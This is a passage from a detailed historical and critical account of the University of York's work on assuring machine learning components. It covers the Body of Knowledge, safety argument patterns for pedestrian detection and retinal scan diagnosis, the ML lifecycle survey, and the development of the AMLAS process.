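Starting from required behaviour was also a response to a weakness in existing practice. ISO 26262 considers the effects of failures, such as a broken sensor or a bug. But a sign detector can miss a sign half hidden by trees even when every part is working as designed, because the training frames included few such signs. In *Assuring Autonomy*, a January 2020 presentation on the Body of Knowledge, McDermid points to a newer car industry document about whether the intended function is safe. Kelly had raised the same issue in 2018, when he listed the assurance of normal functions among the programme's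 challenges.

McDermid's presentation also addresses the problem, raised in the review, of unpredictable surroundings. He proposes limiting the system to a defined set of conditions, called its operational design domain. A car's domain might be main roads in daylight and dry weather. The developers then have to show that the car is safe inside the domain, that it can detect when it is about to leave, and that it can reach a low-risk state if it does, for instance by pulling over. This makes the problem smaller but creates another, because the car may depend on the same cameras and models to recognise the edge of its domain as it does for everything else, and McDermid marks these claims as not independent.

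AMLAS relies on a similar restriction, since its top claim holds only for an environment that somebody has already defined.

### Machine learning in section 2.3

Section 2.3 of the Body of Knowledge, on implementing requirements with machine learning, is the part most like AMLAS. The structure in the 2018 annual report already listed three objectives for this section: the sufficiency of training, the sufficiency of the learning process and the verification of the learned model. A diagram beside them showed three steps: data management, model learning and model verification.

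These correspond closely to the third, fourth and fifth stages of AMLAS, so York had an outline of the middle of the method about two years before the first version came out. The correspondence shows only the order of events, because anyone who trains a neural network collects data, trains and tests, and many people outside York would have divided the work into the same three steps.

Section 2.3 had nothing that matched the first two stages of AMLAS, on scope and safety requirements, so a developer who read only that section would not learn what the model had to achieve for the car to be safe. The Body of Knowledge dealt with requirements in a different part of the second area, where the University of York's *Body of Knowledge* page has separate headings for sensing requirements and understanding requirements.

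Deployment was also absent from the 2018 diagram. In January 2020, McDermid showed a fuller lifecycle, close to one in a survey that York researchers had published in 2019. Data management now included collecting data, preprocessing it, and augmenting it with altered copies of existing examples. Model learning included choosing the model and its settings. Verification included testing and formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A fourth step, model deployment, included integration, monitoring and updating.

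The same diagram placed ML and traditional versions of understanding side by side, and did the same for deciding. A designer could use either kind of software for the same job. In both the diagram and AMLAS, the learned component is a distinct part of a larger system.

McDermid also said in his presentation that there was "no commonly agreed means to argue" the safety of learned functions. He proposed keeping the core of the assurance case the same as for a system without machine learning, and using a confidence argument to deal with the uncertainties. His example was a claim about confidence in the learned model. He said that the team was still experimenting with this approach in the context of ISO 26262, and that he believed its combination of lifecycle and assurance was unique.

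### The practical guidance and its gaps

For almost two years after June 2018, the Body of Knowledge was largely a structure without content. York released the first practical guidance, which came from the York team, the fellows and the demonstrators, on 8 April 2020. By then the structure had 67 "areas for consideration", each with a definition and a description. York also invited anyone in the safety community to contribute. The University of York's *Roundup of 2020* (2021) records more guidance during the year, and in 2021 York reported a total of 35 pieces.

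A copy of the University of York page from March 2025 lists guidance under 27 headings. That is about 40% of the 67 areas, if York counted both in the same way. The headings are far from evenly spread:

| Area | Headings with guidance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defining required behaviour | 6 | Defining operating scenarios |
| Implementing the system | 15 | Using simulation |
| Understanding and controlling deviations | 4 | Identifying sensing deviations |
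| Gaining approval | 2 | Identifying applicable rules and regulations |

Some of this unevenness probably arose because York collected the material from projects, which wrote about what they had worked on. The heading on interactions between people and machines has eight pieces, from fields that include social care, manufacturing and aviation. The heading on verifying learned models has three, one from York and two from the TIGARS and Safe-SCAD projects. Approval, which McDermid called a major focus of the programme, has guidance only on finding and understanding the rules.

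More time and more contributors could have closed the gaps in coverage. Two other problems came from presenting the subject as a list of objectives, and would have remained even if all 67 areas had been filled.

The list did not give an order of work. The heading numbers reflect how York grouped the topics. System-level verification is 2.1, ahead of the requirements for sensing at 2.2.1.1. Identifying the applicable regulations is in the last area, although a company would need to know which laws applied to its car before the end of the work. The order can affect how useful machine learning evidence is, because verification data are of little use if developers set them aside only after choosing a model.

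The list also had no argument connecting the objectives. Suppose the team with the stop-sign detector divides section 2.3 among three engineers. The first documents that the training frames include rain, dusk and fog. The second explains why the learning process was appropriate. The third tests the finished model on signs up to 50 metres away and reports that it found 97% of them. Each report may be an excellent response to its objective, but the safety requirement covers signs up to 80 metres away, and nobody has tested the model on signs between 50 and 80 metres away.

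If the team had to write an argument, they would need to explain how a test at 50 metres supports a claim about 80 metres, which would make the missing evidence hard to overlook. Two of the three objectives also require a developer to judge whether something is sufficient, which can't be done by ticking a box. Ten thousand frames may be plenty for one requirement and far too few for another. McDermid made a similar point about testing whole vehicles. He gave a figure of about 3.7 million miles between fatal accidents for human drivers in developed countries, said that road tests alone could never be enough, and concluded that developers would need arguments to justify their chosen combination of tests and simulation.

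McDermid had said at the outset that the Body of Knowledge was not a safety case, so none of this makes it a failure by its own standards. A reference collection also has advantages over a fixed process. A hospital project could contribute what it had learned about nurses and medication pumps without first agreeing on a complete method with people who build excavators. A developer with a specific question could go straight to the relevant page.

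The Body of Knowledge stayed online but became less important. In April 2020 York called it "the central pillar to all elements of our work". York's *A year in review 2021* (2022) led with AMLAS, which people in 18 countries had downloaded around 700 times. York now keeps the Body of Knowledge in an archive of the programme's past work, together with the demonstrator projects. Its page of definitions was still online in July 2026. The latest version of the Body of Knowledge's structure that York offers for download is from July 2019, so the outline seems to have stayed the same while people added guidance to it.

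### How far the funder shaped the method

The Foundation had a large influence on the subject of York's research. It commissioned the review that pointed to the assurance of learning systems, then paid for a programme on that subject. It probably also affected the style of the work. Lane and his co-authors had recommended "living laboratories", meaning trials in real infrastructure, and Kelly's account of the programme puts real-world demonstrators first.

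There is much less evidence that the review influenced the method itself. The review discusses certification, testing and specifications, but it does not propose safety cases, argument patterns or GSN, all of which York had been developing since the 1990s. It also doesn't suggest that engineers should argue about one component at a time or build the argument in stages.

Kelly writes in his slides that the programme will work "bottom up". The phrase appears next to the word "demonstrators", so it more likely means that York would draw general guidance from particular projects than that it had decided to begin with components and leave the whole system until later.

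If the Foundation had dictated the method, AMLAS would probably look different. The review's greatest concern was with machines that keep learning in service, and it treated off-line learning as a compromise, which AMLAS accepts. Most likely, York's researchers chose a problem they could solve with the tools they had, and the Foundation let them.

This is an inference from public documents, which contain little about the relationship between the Foundation and York. Kelly mentions a contract but gives only its start date, its length and the sums involved. The Foundation's staff may have asked for something more practical than a collection of web pages, or they may have left the decision entirely to York. York's interest in the problem predated the grant. Kurd and Kelly published their safety criteria for neural networks in 2003, nine years before the Foundation existed.

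## The first argument patterns for machine learning, 2017 to 2019

The Body of Knowledge listed things that the developers of a learned component should establish, but gave no argument connecting them. The programme's researchers published their first patterns for such an argument in 2019. They worked on two examples, a system that reads eye scans and a network that detects pedestrians. They worked on the second with engineers from the car industry, who had already written their own argument.

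### Arguing from the causes of failure

In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) consider a neural network that finds objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid hitting them. They leave broken hardware and programming errors to ISO 26262 and deal with functional insufficiencies, their term for sensors or learned functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the job. Their top claim is that the remaining risk from these insufficiencies is acceptable.

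They argue that nobody can judge this claim without knowing about the rest of the car. A requirement on the network might specify how far away it must locate a person, how precisely, and how often it may miss someone or report someone who isn't there. Those numbers depend on the car's speed and brakes. Finding a person 10 metres ahead is enough only if the car can react in time, and at 50 km/h it covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds.

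The three authors therefore recommend giving each component a contract. In 2001 Kelly had proposed contracts between the modules of a safety case, but here the contract describes the component itself. It lists assumptions, for example that the camera's resolution is high enough to show a person 100 metres away, and guarantees that must hold whenever the assumptions are true. The argument about the network can then focus on the guarantees. Engineers responsible for the whole car must show that the assumptions are true and the guarantees strong enough.

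Below the top claim, the argument deals with five possible causes of trouble:

- The training data may not reflect the environment in which the car will drive.
- The environment may change after training, for instance because other drivers behave differently around self-driving cars.
- The network may give very different answers for images that look almost the same.
- Lenses, filters or software in the car may process images differently from the equipment used in training.
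- Engineers may later change the camera or mount it at a different height.

Simon Burton, a safety expert at the German engineering company Bosch and a fellow of the York programme, illustrated the third cause in a 2018 University of York blog post, *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*. In his example, a network might give an 83% probability that an object is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it might give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

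The 2017 paper suggests several kinds of evidence, including checks on how well the training data cover known dangerous situations, tests with computer-generated images, and comparisons with radar while the car is driving. It contains no test results and says that its example is not a comprehensive safety case. As with the hazards in the press example, dealing with the five causes makes the car safe only if there are no other important causes.

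### What a test score says about the road

Two years later, Burton and Lydia Gauerhof wrote a follow-up, *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), with Bibhuti Bhusan Sethy of Bosch and with Habli and Hawkins of York. They started from a pattern that York had just developed for the eye-scan system, and wanted to know when a good test score is a reason to believe that a network will perform well on the road.

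They express the problem in symbols. Let *i* be any input the network might receive and *M*(*i*) the trained model's output for it. *A*(*i*) means that the input meets the assumptions in the contract, and *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) means that the output satisfies the guarantees. Ideally, *G* would hold for every input for which *A* holds. No image detector is that good, so they ask for a probability above some required level *p*:

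P( *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) | *A*(*i*) ) > *p*.

Engineers can't measure this directly, because they can't test every image that a camera might record. They have a test set *S*, a measure *E* such as the proportion of tests passed, and a target *t*. Their evidence supports the claim only if

*E*(*S*) > *t* implies P( *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) | *A*(*i*) ) > *p*.

Burton and colleagues offer these definitions to stimulate discussion, not as a complete mathematical model. They give no method for finding a test set that makes the implication true, and it can easily be false. Suppose *p* is 99% and a detector passes on 995 of 1,000 test frames, with all five failures among the ten frames in which a parked car hides someone's legs. On a street where one frame in ten shows someone hidden this way, the detector would pass on only about 95% of frames.

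A confidence argument therefore has to support four claims. The first two are that the test set can expose the faults that matter and that it is representative of the inputs the car will meet. The other two are that the test score correlates with real performance and that engineers can extrapolate from it even where the causes of failure are unknown.

Burton and colleagues tried this on partly hidden pedestrians. They trained a small neural network on CityPersons, a public collection of street images, and looked for feature maps that responded to the lower half of the body. A feature map is a grid of numbers, computed partway through the network, that shows where a learned visual pattern occurs in the image. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. The ten maps they list were active for 80% to 85% of the pedestrians before masking and 5% to 25%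 after.

They take this as a sign that the network may focus too much on the lower body, which a count of hits and misses would not reveal. The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages. The researchers chose maps that responded to lower bodies, so a large drop was to be expected, and they do not report how many masked pedestrians the network missed. In the one masked example they print, the network still detects the woman. They showed that some of the network's internal features depend on visible legs, but not that it fails to detect people whose legs are hidden.

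Burton and colleagues also assessed a technique for proving that small changes to an image can't alter the network's answer. It checks the whole region around an image, but only for images that someone has chosen, and it is unclear how its results relate to performance on the road. They concluded that existing ways of evaluating performance provide evidence of "only limited value" for a safety case, and that engineers would need to combine several.

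York's later work shares two features with these papers. The argument about the learned component depends on a separate argument about the surrounding system, as in the 2017 contract. The 2019 driving paper has an extra assurance claim point for the performance evidence itself, and York's revised pattern of 2020 also includes one.

### Two networks for reading eye scans

The York group's most detailed example came from medicine. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that the AI company DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system uses a three-dimensional scan of the retina, made with reflected near-infrared light, to suggest how urgently the patient needs to see a specialist.

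The system has two neural networks. The first, the segmentation network, produces a tissue map by labelling each point in the scan as one of 15 things, such as healthy retina, fluid, or a gap where the patient blinked. The developers trained it on 877 scans. Eye specialists labelled only about three of the 128 slices in each scan by hand, which was roughly as much work as labelling 21 full scans.

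The second network, the classification network, receives only the tissue map, not the scan. It gives one of four suggestions: urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only. It also reports which of several eye conditions are present. The developers trained it on tissue maps that the first network had produced from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients, each labelled with a diagnosis and a referral decision. The finished system uses five separately trained copies of each network and averages the 25 resulting answers.

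The developers tested the system on 997 other patients. Clinicians determined the right answer for each patient from the full medical records, including what had happened after the scan. The system was wrong in 55 cases, an error rate of 5.5%. Four retina specialists and four optometrists from Moorfields judged the same scans, and the best two had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%. When the experts could also see a photograph of the retina and notes on the patient, they improved, and five of the eight did about as well as the system.

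Picardi and Habli (2019), in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning*, set out the reasoning behind these results as an argument in GSN. They wrote one part for each network. The first claims that the segmentation network produces detailed maps that people can interpret, and the second that the classification network performs as well as experts or better. Without the surrounding context, the second part is very short:

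1. Claim: the network achieves or exceeds expert performance in diagnosis and referral.
2. Evidence: its results on the test patients.

Drawing the argument revealed a claim with little support. Clinicians can look at the tissue map, which should help them understand a suggestion, but it was unclear how far they would accept the map or find it useful. Picardi and Habli marked that claim as still to be developed. They also pointed out that clinicians can inspect only the first network's output in this way. A doctor can see which areas the system has labelled as fluid, but not why the second network recommended a routine referral based on that map.

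Some of the evidence in their own argument is also only loosely connected to the claim it supports. For the segmentation network, they cite scores of 99.21 and 99.93 on two makes of scanner, where 100 means that the system ranks every urgent case above every non-urgent case and 50 is no better than chance. These scores measure how well both networks together pick out urgent cases. Because the classification network was the same for both scanners, the scores support the claim that the maps work for either one, but they don't measure how accurately the segmentation network labels tissue.

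Picardi and Habli noticed that both parts of their argument had much the same structure, and outlined a preliminary pattern. The pattern includes a performance claim, the evidence for it, and context about the technology, the setting, the benchmark and the data. They say their argument does not directly address patient safety.

The two then wrote a second paper in 2019, with Hawkins and Paterson, about what this kind of argument leaves out. They found six gaps: the clinical setting, the benchmark, the choice of model, the training data, the test data and the learning process. They do not call these faults in the original study, which was research and not a safety case. DeepMind had said that the system would have to become a product and go through clinical trials and regulatory approval before anyone used it in practice.

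### The six gaps

De Fauw and colleagues published enough detail to show what each gap could mean for a patient.

All their scans came from one hospital trust, with 32 sites in and around London, so the clinical setting is narrow. The scanner alone can make a large difference. When the developers gave the original system scans from a second make of machine, it suggested the wrong referral in 46.6% of cases. After they retrained the segmentation network with 152 scans from that machine, the error rate fell to 3.4%. In a small trial with a third make, the error rate was 16.4% at first and 9.8% after retraining with six scans. A clinic with a fourth make would need a way to find out whether its scanner was suitable before the system put patients in the wrong queue.

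Expert performance was a less demanding benchmark than it sounds, because the eight experts all agreed on only 63.5% of cases, even when they had all the information. An error rate also counts every mistake equally, although sending a healthy person to a specialist does much less harm than sending home someone who is about to lose their sight. De Fauw and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving each type of mistake penalty points. For patients in urgent need, the points corresponded roughly to the weeks of treatment they might lose, and the system had a lower average penalty than any of the experts. This is a better comparison, but it is still with people, and it doesn't establish how many urgent patients the system may delay, or for how long, before it is unsafe.

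The developers also trained a single network that went straight from the scan to the referral, and its error rate was 5.5%, the same as that of the two networks together. They preferred the two-stage design because doctors can inspect the tissue map and because a new scanner requires retraining only the first stage. The map makes patients safer only if it helps doctors notice mistakes. De Fauw and colleagues did not test whether doctors who see the map catch more wrong referrals than doctors who see only the suggestion.

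Before the research began, the developers removed conditions with fewer than ten cases from the data. This was reasonable, since a network can't learn much from so few examples, but a clinic must still see patients with rare diseases. The system still has to choose one of its four answers for a condition that was missing from its training data. In addition, about 9% of the training scans belonged to the observation-only group, compared with 25% of the test cases. The difference may be harmless, but someone would have to explain why.

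The test data included 252 patients who needed an urgent referral, and the system didn't suggest observation alone for any of them. With no failures in 252 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. DeepMind wrote that Moorfields received more than 1,000 referrals for these scans every day. If a quarter of those patients were urgent, as in the test set, a rate of 1.2% would mean about three failures a day. The true rate may well be far lower, but this test can't show that. The test data for the second make of scanner included only 34 urgent patients.

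It is also unclear whether the developers tested the tissue maps on separate data. The paper calls 224 hand-labelled scans a test set in one place and a validation set in another, and the developers used the validation set to choose the network's settings. If both passages describe the same scans, the maps had no separate test, although the referral decisions did.

The last gap is in the account of the learning process. The developers left out two common precautions against overfitting in the segmentation network because preliminary experiments had shown no improvement, but they don't give the results of those experiments. The paper also reports 7,621 patients in the classification network's training set and 927 in its validation set, which add up to 8,548, but gives a total of 7,981 for the two sets. Some patients may have had scans in both sets, or the developers may have counted some people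 twice. Scans of the same person may look alike, so shared patients could have made the network seem better during development than it was. Neither explanation would affect the 5.5% error rate, because the 997 test patients were additional to those in the two sets.

### One claim and five claim points

The York group's proposed pattern keeps the simple core, a single performance claim supported by test results, and adds five assurance claim points around it. These points, which come from the 2011 paper, mark where an argument needs a separate confidence argument. The five points cover six gaps because one covers both the choice of model and the learning process.

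| Claim point | Gap that it handles | Where the answer has to come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical setting | The case for the wider clinical system |
| 2 | Benchmark | The case for the wider clinical system |
| 3 | Choice of model and learning process | The development of the model |
| 4 | Training data | The development of the model |
| 5 | Test data | The testing of the model |

A reviewer can check whether 252 urgent patients are enough by reading the confidence argument for the test data. That argument should contain the calculation about failure rates and any explanation of why the hospital considers the remaining uncertainty acceptable. The missing experiments on overfitting would go under the third point.

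The developers have, or could get, what they need for the last three points. They can publish their preliminary experiments, collect more scans or test the system on more urgent patients. But Burton and colleagues state in their driving version that the arguments for the first two points must consider the overall system.

Two imaginary clinics show why. In the first, a doctor looks at every scan within a day, and the system only decides which ones come first. In the second, the system's suggestion is entered directly into the appointment schedule, and patients with a routine referral wait three months. The same network, with a 5.5% error rate, is much more dangerous in the second clinic. If a patient with a fast-growing problem is wrongly given a routine referral there, the three-month wait may cause them to lose the sight in an eye, whereas the first clinic's doctor would see the scan within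 a day. More tests of the network can't reveal this difference, because it comes from the waiting times and the doctor.

Whether matching a specialist is a good enough benchmark also depends on what the system replaces. A system slightly weaker than the two best specialists at Moorfields makes patients worse off if they would otherwise see those specialists, but it might help them a great deal if they would otherwise wait months to see anyone. Picardi and Habli had left open whether developers should argue that a system is better than people or that its benefits outweigh its risks, and knowledge of the model alone isn't enough to decide.

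For the car, the two points are the assumptions and guarantees of the 2017 contract. One argument must show that the assumptions about roads and equipment are valid, and another must show that the required performance is high enough for the whole car to be safe.

The sixth point in the driving paper covers the performance evidence. It differs from the fifth, which covers the test data, because even a well-chosen set of test patients can produce a misleading score. If the developers reported only the total error rate for the 997 patients, a reader would learn nothing about delays to urgent treatment.

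York organised its pattern around the setting, benchmark, model and data, whereas Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann had used causes of failure. A list of causes may always be incomplete, but every project of this kind has those four elements, so a developer is less likely to overlook one. However, some dangers have no obvious place in York's pattern. The 2017 argument had a claim about changes in the environment and another about later changes to the equipment. In the retinal pattern, a developer worried about next year's scanner would probably have to raise it under the clinical setting.

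### How far the evidence went

The retinal work was a desk study. Picardi and Habli used only the reasoning and data in the original paper, so they could identify missing information but not supply it. DeepMind's records may contain good answers to some of the questions above. A developer who used the pattern during a project would still have time to collect more data or run another test.

The group had also examined only one field in detail. The driving example used a network that the researchers had trained for their experiment, and its requirements had placeholders, such as "X pixels" for the width of a pedestrian, where a real project would have numbers. According to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), Ward and Habli published another pattern in 2020, on whether a model is interpretable enough, and demonstrated it on the same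 retinal system. The early patterns were therefore based on less varied examples than one might expect from the number of papers.

None of this work produced a safety case for a system in use. In Eye on Optics' *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, Pearse Keane, who led the collaboration between Moorfields and DeepMind, says that the algorithm was still not in routine use six years after the 2018 paper. There was therefore no record of patient outcomes to test the argument against. The retinal study also did not show whether a regulator would find such an argument convincing. Picardi and Habli doubted that regulators were ready to assess machine learning evidence, and cited an earlier warning from Kelly that independent assessors of a new technology may know much less about it than its developers.

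A more immediate difficulty for developers was that the pattern marked five places that needed a confidence argument but gave little help with writing one. For example, it did not list the properties that training data should have, or the work needed to show that the data had them. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* that the 2019 paper had discussed these arguments only briefly.

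## From an argument pattern to a staged process, 2019 to 2020

The York group's 2019 pattern showed where developers needed a confidence argument, and a separate York project had already gathered much of the material for writing one. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) reviewed over two decades of research to find methods that could produce evidence that a learned component is safe enough for its intended use. Rob Ashmore worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and was a fellow of the York programme. Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson worked at York and later helped write AMLAS.

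Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the survey had provided the "initial basis" for AMLAS. The survey listed things to check but did not include a safety argument. The York group combined that list with a safety argument in a short workshop paper in February 2020.

### Fourteen properties

Ashmore and his co-authors start from the premise that assuring an engineered product requires understanding the process that made it. Earlier surveys had covered only parts of that process, such as the formal verification of neural networks. Salay and Czarnecki's guide for car software came closer to covering all of it, but usually gave one method for each activity and dealt only with supervised learning.

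The survey divides the ML lifecycle into the same four stages as McDermid's January 2020 presentation: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Model learning includes adjusting the hyperparameters, which are the settings of the training procedure, and developers may start from a model already trained for a related task. The team returns to an earlier stage when a later one gives a bad result. For example, if a sign detector fails its verification tests in fog, the developers may have to collect foggy images and retrain the detector.

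For each stage, Ashmore and colleagues list the properties its output should have, which they call desiderata, and the methods for achieving them. They also give a numbered list of the problems that no method yet solves.

| Stage | Output | Desiderata | Methods | Open challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data management | Training and verification data | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate | 18 | 11 |
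| Model learning | A trained model | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable | 13 | 10 |
| Model verification | Verification results | Comprehensive, contextually relevant, comprehensible | 19 | 8 |
| Model deployment | A model working inside a system | Fit for purpose, tolerated, adaptable | 12 | 6 |

Of the desiderata, AMLAS later adopted those for data most directly. Relevant data match the place where the system will work, so a dataset of German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads. Accurate data have correct measurements and labels. Labels can be hard to get right because two people labelling the same image may disagree about whether someone walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

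Balance and completeness are easy to confuse. Balance concerns the data set alone, mainly whether it has enough examples of each class. Completeness is how well the data covers the conditions found in the real world. A data set with a thousand frames of every British road sign, all taken in sunshine, would be balanced but far from complete.

To say what data should be complete with respect to, the survey defines a set of inputs *I* and three subsets of it. *I* contains everything that the model can accept. For greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, that is 256^65,536 images, and almost all of them look like static. The useful subsets are much smaller:

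- *O*, the operational domain, contains inputs that the model may receive in its intended surroundings.
- *F*, the failure domain, contains inputs that it may receive when something else in the system has failed.
- *A*, the adversarial domain, contains inputs that it may receive from an attacker.

A picture taken with a fly on the lens belongs in *O*, because flies are part of the environment, while one taken through a cracked lens belongs in *F*. Developers can collect the fly pictures by driving in summer, but they will probably have to create most of the cracked-lens pictures, because breaking cameras on the road is expensive and may be dangerous.

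Among the desiderata for a model, "performant" means it scores well on measures that matter to the system around it, and "robust" means it still works when inputs differ from the training data, for example on a flooded road or after a sensor has failed. An interpretable model gives people some way to analyse its decisions. A reusable model, or part of it, can be used in a system its developers did not have in mind.

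Verification results should be contextually relevant. For a car, knowing how much rain the model can handle is more useful than knowing how much image contrast it can handle. Results should also be comprehensible. Ashmore and colleagues give the example "The model does not identify white cars driving away from us on forest roads". Developers who read that know which pictures to collect next, which would be hard to work out from a list of failed image numbers.

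The deployment desiderata depend on the system as much as on the model, so the same model can be fit for purpose in one system but not in another. "Tolerated" means the wider system can handle an occasional wrong answer, which Ashmore and colleagues think is necessary because learned components will rarely be as reliable as conventional ones.

### Where the methods ran out

The survey has a table for each stage that matches methods to activities and desiderata. One row covers experimental design, or choosing in advance which combinations of conditions to record. Developers can use it when they collect or augment data. The table lists it as supporting relevance and completeness, and partly supporting balance.

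A developer worried about one desideratum can read down its column to find suitable methods, and a nearly empty column indicates a gap in the research. The column for accurate data has few entries. Ashmore and colleagues suggest this is because researchers often work with the same public data sets, so rarely have to think about how to collect and label data. Few methods helped with reuse or interpretability. Only two helped with updating a model in service, possibly because hardly any manufacturer yet had a large fleet of autonomous machines to update.

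The survey lists 35 open challenges, 11 of which concern data. Only one of those 11, how imbalanced data affects the model's performance, relates to the core process of learning a model. The others include detecting examples that an attacker has planted and showing that artificial images are realistic enough.

A long list of methods can be misleading, and one of the verification challenges, measuring test coverage, is an example. Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests have run. A neural network runs much the same code for every input, so a handful of images might cover nearly all of it and show almost nothing about how the network behaves. Researchers had proposed replacements, such as measuring how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate. But nobody had shown what reaching a given level of coverage achieves, so a developer couldn't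 say whether 90% was good.

Ashmore and colleagues derived the list of desiderata from the research they had reviewed, not from an analysis of accidents or hazards, so it could omit a property that researchers had neglected. The four properties are sensible, but the survey does not show that data with all of them lead to a safe model. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still named the safety justification for the data desiderata as an open question.

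The survey also assumes that developers already have requirements for the model when they begin to collect data, and it leaves out the assurance of the whole system as too large a subject.

In July 2019, the University of York published a notice, *Assuring the machine learning lifecycle* (2019), inviting comments on the paper while a journal was reviewing it. Paterson, Calinescu and Ashmore (2021) published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in ACM Computing Surveys. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson also presented the lifecycle as guidance for developers in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, part of the Body of Knowledge.

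### A new top claim

Picardi and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop on AI safety in New York on 7 February 2020. Of its five authors, Picardi, Hawkins and Habli had worked on the retinal pattern, Calinescu on the survey, and Paterson on both. A year later the same five published AMLAS with Yan Jia.

They begin by pointing out that an argument pattern gives developers the claims they must make, but doesn't specify the evidence they need or the work that would produce it. Suppose the team building the stop-sign detector has to support the claim that its training data are sufficient. The team might count the images, check a sample of the labels or compare the weather in the images with British weather records. The pattern alone gives no reason to choose one of these over another, or to do all three.

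Picardi and colleagues respond with a revised pattern, a second pattern for writing confidence arguments, and a process that generates the evidence for both.

The main claim in the retinal pattern was about performance. The new main claim is that the model "satisfies ML safety requirements in the defined operating context". A detector that finds 99% of all road signs performs well, but it may still break a safety requirement if most of the signs it misses are stop signs. A good overall score is therefore no longer enough evidence, and verification results must show that the model meets each safety requirement.

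This claim supports a broader one, that the component's contribution to the safety of the system is acceptably managed. The broader claim also depends on three others, about integrating, monitoring and updating the component.

The revised pattern has six assurance claim points, which cover the operating environment, the ML safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence. Developers now have to defend the safety requirements instead of the benchmark, which was the subject of one of the points in the retinal pattern and required them to defend the comparison with human experts.

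### One pattern for every confidence argument

A developer might expect to need six different templates for six confidence arguments. Picardi and colleagues provide one, with blanks for the details:

1. Top claim: {activities} ensure {desiderata} for {artefact}.
2. Strategy: deal with each desideratum in turn.
3. Sub-claim, repeated for each desideratum: the artefact has this property.
4. Support for each sub-claim: a particular activity ensured it, as the evidence from that activity shows.

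An artefact here is anything the project produces, such as a data set or a model. Much of what goes into the blanks comes from the survey, which had already listed the activities at each stage and the desired properties of the artefacts they produce.

In the paper, Picardi and colleagues fill in the pattern for a model, using the desiderata that it be performant, robust and interpretable. They leave out "reusable" because it matters less for safety. To argue that the model is performant, a developer claims that the performance measures suit the requirement, that the training process and hyperparameters give the required performance, and that the model meets its targets. A model performance report supports the claim about targets. The other claims in the example have no evidence yet because the example is meant to show the structure of the argument.

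One claim under robustness is that the developers have identified real-world situations in which the model is not robust. This is unusual in a safety argument because developers can support it only by looking for failures. It could slightly reduce the confirmation bias that Leveson had criticised in safety cases, although a developer who found only trivial failures could still make the claim.

The pattern's wording is stronger than the evidence will usually be. It refers to activities that "ensure" desiderata, but carrying out an activity doesn't guarantee its result. In the example for the model, one claim is that augmenting the training data has improved robustness, but a model can improve and still perform poorly. The claim above it, that the model is sufficiently robust, also needs a measurement and a threshold.

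Developers also need a reason to believe that the chosen desiderata are sufficient. Picardi and colleagues say they must be, but do not explain how to show this. Their diagram of the pattern has two more assurance claim points, which they do not discuss. If each of these needs its own confidence argument with further claim points, developers will have to decide where to stop.

### Five stages and four lanes

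The process keeps the four stages in the survey and adds an earlier one for eliciting requirements. Ashmore and colleagues had assumed that the requirements already existed.

Picardi and colleagues draw the process as a chart with stages running from left to right and four horizontal lanes crossing them all. The two middle lanes contain activities, one for development and one for assurance, and the outer lanes contain what those activities produce. While developers train a model, the people responsible for assurance examine the training. The development and assurance lanes are separate because the York group preferred the two kinds of work to be independent.

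Picardi and colleagues based the process on existing practice, which they had discussed with experts at organisations that were developing learned components for safety-related tasks. They then added the activities and documents that a safety argument would need. They do not name the organisations or say how many people they spoke to, so it is hard to judge how typical the existing practice was.

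During requirements elicitation, the team starts with the system's safety requirements and a description of where and how the system will operate. It produces ML safety requirements and a confidence argument, which has to show that the new requirements keep the intent of the original ones, leave nothing out and are unambiguous. Keeping the intent is one of the 4+1 principles that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly set out for ordinary software in 2013.

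Data management produces the data sets and the confidence arguments for them. In one of the paper's examples, a component must identify medical conditions in scans from UK hospitals. To be complete, the data must include scans from all four models of MRI machine that those hospitals use, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four. A set with 10,000 scans from one machine and a single scan from each of the others would meet this requirement, so a developer would also need to specify how many scans must come from each machine.

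Another example concerns pedestrians pushing bicycles, who had caused earlier systems to fail. The training set must contain "sufficient samples" of them, and the evidence is an analysis showing that they are not under-represented. This requirement also doesn't specify a number, so developers would have to justify one.

In model learning, the developers train a model, test it, change something and try again. They then compare the best candidates with the acceptance criteria. One example requires training to take the impact of mistakes into account, because mistaking an adult for a child is better than mistaking an adult for a tree. The developers therefore choose a loss function that penalises the second mistake more heavily. As evidence, they report how often the model confuses each pair of classes.

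For model verification, the assurance team evaluates the finished model. It works out its own tests from the requirements, which can expose assumptions the developers made without noticing. It then runs the tests and, where possible, uses formal methods to prove that the model has certain properties. It also writes a report justifying its choice of tests and proofs.

One verification example shows how hard it is to write a good ML requirement. In it, the component must keep working when someone has altered its inputs to fool it. Picardi and colleagues turn this into a requirement that a small change to any input should not alter the result. The evidence comes from SMT solvers, programs that check whether any values satisfy a set of mathematical conditions.

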